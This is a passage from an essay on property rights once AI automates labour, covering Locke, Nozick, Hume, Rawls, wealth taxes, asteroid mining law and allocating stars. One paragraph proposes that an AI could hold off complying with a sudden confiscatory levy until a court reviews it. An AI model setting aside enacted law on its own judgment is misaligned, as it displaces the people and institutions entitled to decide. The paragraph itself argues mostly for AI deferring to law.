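A reader of the essay pointed out that biological weapons endanger people much more than a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have strong reason to disarm a population that could blackmail it. Widespread ownership looks like a safer source of influence, provided people become owners before they need that influence.

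### Why protect the holdings of one particular day?

People usually defend unequal wealth by saying that it rewards effort and encourages production. These defences give little reason to protect the woman's shares once machines do the work, and they don't explain why her neighbour should suffer forever for selling a month too early. Defenders of existing holdings need a theory that doesn't depend on future work.

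On Locke's theory, the people whose labour built an AI company own it, and so does anyone who buys it from them. The woman paid willing sellers for her shares, so her title looks sound. But it also has to meet Locke's condition that owners leave "enough and as good" for others. He thought fencing off farmland usually met this condition because enclosed land produced so much more food, and he claimed that a day labourer in England lived better than a king in America.

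The labourer shared in that plenty through his wages. If AI companies took over most of the land and energy and hired nobody, the neighbour could be worse off than if nobody owned those things, and Locke's defence of enclosure wouldn't apply. Paying him enough to cover the loss would meet the objection. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, notes that Locke himself thought people too poor to feed and clothe themselves had a right to some support.

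Robert Nozick adopted a weaker version of Locke's condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether an appropriation makes others worse off than they would be if they could still use the thing freely. Losing out to a competitor doesn't count as being made worse off, and neither does being refused a drug that nobody would have had without its inventor. An AI company could therefore put the neighbour out of work without wronging him, as long as it had not taken the natural resources he needed.

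Nozick's theory is much stricter about how owners got their wealth. A holding is just only if it came through a just acquisition or transfer, and any injustice along the way should be rectified. If a company trained its models on stolen books, it owes the authors something, and they are entitled to part of its shareholders' gains. Much older wrongs, such as slavery and the seizure of land, also helped determine who had money to invest when AI companies began selling shares.

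Full automation makes these debts more urgent. At a return of 20 percent a year, $10,000 wrongly withheld from someone on the day full automation began would grow to about $91 million in 50 years, and the victim couldn't earn it back by working. Nobody could trace every past injustice, but Nozick suggested that a rough remedy might be to organise society to benefit whichever group ended up worst off. Nozick's theory, though famous for opposing redistribution, could therefore support a large transfer before anyone treated existing holdings as settled.

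Lindsay defends existing holdings without claiming that anyone deserves them. On the Humean view, property rules let people who disagree about fairness live and plan together, but only if some questions stay settled. The convention therefore starts by accepting what people already possess, whether they obtained it "by means fair or foul". If a court reopened the woman's title whenever someone proposed a better principle of justice, nobody could rely on owning anything.

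This is the best argument for leaving her shares alone, but Lindsay explains that a convention lasts only while people believe it serves everyone's long-run interest. If the neighbour has no shares and can't earn any, he gains little from a rule that protects other people's. A dividend would give him a reason to support the rule. But if owners had machines to defend their property, he would be like Hume's weak creatures, and the argument would give the owners no reason to pay him a dividend.

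Kop proposes a principle of "equal relative abundance", based on John Rawls's view that inequalities must benefit the people who have least. Everyone would receive adequate amounts of a defined set of goods, and those amounts would rise as technology improved. Some people could have more because of their work, talent, luck or enterprise, but only if this also made the least advantaged better off.

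Under this principle, founders could keep large stakes as long as the prospect of those stakes led them to build useful companies. After full automation, the woman would have to show that her owning shares still helped people like her neighbour, perhaps because owners reinvest more than a government would. Kop's principle protects the neighbour best, but it makes every large holding depend on a calculation that economists would probably always dispute, which creates the kind of uncertainty the Humean convention exists to prevent.

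None of the theories implies that the woman is wrong to own shares, and each can support giving her neighbour something. They differ mainly on whether he has a claim to it and how much of her fortune could go to meet that claim.

### Does a tax break a rule to respect property?

Mowshowitz calls a wealth tax the central "nice" case of not respecting private property. Many followers of Locke would agree. As Lindsay describes their view, people have property rights before any state exists, and taxes beyond what a minimal state needs violate those rights. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argued instead that property rights are partly the product of a legal system that taxes pay for, so nobody has a prior claim to all of their pretax income.

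Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, because they make a person work some hours for other people's purposes. A tax on dividends from robots forces nobody to work. He could still object that the dividends belong to the shareholder, but his most famous argument against taxation would no longer apply in an automated economy.

A tax can take as much as a seizure. If a government takes 1 percent of a fortune every year for 50 years, the owner ends up with about 40 percent less than she would otherwise have had, the same as if it had seized 40 percent on the first day. The difference is that she can plan around a tax that she knows about, that applies to everyone in her position and that she can challenge in court. Bentham valued property for this kind of security.

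AI is best built to treat taxation as part of the law that defines what people own. It should regard the tax due on the woman's dividends as money she owes. It shouldn't help her evade the tax or excuse her from paying because it prefers Locke, or collect more than the law requires because it prefers Rawls. An AI that applied its own theory of property would be setting tax policy for everyone it dealt with.

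This doesn't make every law called a tax acceptable. A sudden levy of 99 percent on the holdings of one unpopular group is expropriation by a change of law. An AI could reasonably wait for a court to review it, as with other laws that take away someone's property. Some cases will fall in between, such as the land tax that slowly forces the woman out of her home.

### May anyone own an asteroid?

An unclaimed asteroid has no owner whose expectations a new rule could upset, so legislators have much more freedom than they do with company shares. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to appropriate any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

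Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues from the left that space should remain humanity's common property, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's ban covers private owners as well as states, and whether a company may own material after removing it from the ground. Until recently, according to Common Wealth, most interpreters thought the treaty ruled out all these forms of ownership, since private property traditionally needs a state to guarantee it.

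Governments have some room to decide who should own new wealth. TalksOnLaw's *Outer Space*, based on an interview with the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, explains that treaties and custom govern rights in space, but national regulation puts them into effect. A 2015 US law lets the country's citizens own the resources they extract from an asteroid, without claiming the asteroid itself.

Under the Moon Treaty of 1979, which few countries have joined, natural resources "in place" can't become anyone's property. In *Beyond UNISPACE*, Dennis O'Brien reads the treaty as allowing some private rights, because it also provides for rules on commercial use, and companies couldn't sell resources they didn't own. In slides about a United Nations working group on space resources, whose mandate runs until 2027, O'Brien proposes giving companies property rights in exchange for public obligations.

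Theories of property differ more sharply over the asteroid than over the shares. A Lockean would ask whether the first company to arrive had mixed its labour with the asteroid. Nozick wondered whether an astronaut who cleared a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. If a robot probe did the clearing, it is even less clear whose labour it was. Taking one asteroid among millions would leave "enough and as good" for others, as Locke required, but taking the few that are rich in metal and easy to reach might not.

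Nobody has ever stolen the asteroid, so there is no injustice in its own past for rectification to correct. But if past injustice helps explain who can afford a probe, giving asteroids to whoever arrives first would pass that advantage on. The Humean argument for settled holdings also doesn't support the first company's claim until the company has settled there and others have come to rely on that claim. Before then, any rule simple enough for everyone to recognise would do, including equal shares. Under Kop's principle, a company could keep its profits only if the arrangement also benefited the people who had least.

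Claims also needn't be private. O'Brien's *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* uses the economist Elinor Ostrom's classification of resources by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether those others can be kept out. Mining an asteroid leaves less metal for others, but the law decides whether a miner may keep them away. If a public authority issued temporary mining licences, it could also share out the rent.

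### Dividing the stars

Rules for distant stars matter even more, because later generations could hardly correct them. Mowshowitz asks what it would mean to tax a galaxy. Forethought's nightwatchmen might collect the tax locally, but any payment from Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years to reach Earth. The initial division would therefore have to achieve most of what taxes achieve on Earth. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* calls it especially promising to decide in advance how to allocate property in space and settle disputes over it.

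The AI Futures Project addressed this question in the epilogue to *AI 2040* and in its space governance supplement. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical response, the plan would distribute claims to space widely and let people sell them. Rich people could then trade assets on Earth for other people's galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI would shape who owns the universe. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell. It also raises the option of releasing 10 percent of the resources now, another 10 percent in a century and another in a millennium.

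People might sell their claims on future wealth very cheaply. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a claim that will pay a quadrillion dollars in a thousand years is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent today. Its owner would gladly exchange it for lunch, and a few very patient buyers could collect almost everything. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a small group gained control within a decade.

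The response would make the claims inalienable, so that nobody could sell, pledge or lease them for long periods. The reason, which answers Mowshowitz's question about Andromeda, is that a person who could live as long as her energy lasted might use a thousand galaxies to live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The luxuries an ordinary fortune buys matter less and less as it grows, but extra years of life might not lose their value in the same way. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person who can already live for billions of years is badly off because someone else can live for trillions, and it is hard to feel confident either way.

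As with the woman's house, a ban would block sales that people wanted. The alternative in the same response is to divide only the stars within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years for later generations to allocate. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell alone would hold seven times as many as the first, so a mistake in the first division would affect only a small part of the total.

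Later rounds would give people a reason to have more descendants or copies. If each round gives everyone an equal share, a group that starts as 1 percent of the population and doubles every 25 years will receive about 91 percent of a round held 250 years later, assuming everyone else's numbers stay constant. Trammell and Patel describe the same effect on Earth, where a permanent cap on inequality would eventually leave most of the wealth to the descendants of the people who have the most children. When a reader raised the problem of cloning, the suggested solution was to count all clones of a person as one claimant. This would work for identical copies, but legislators would still have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as someone new.
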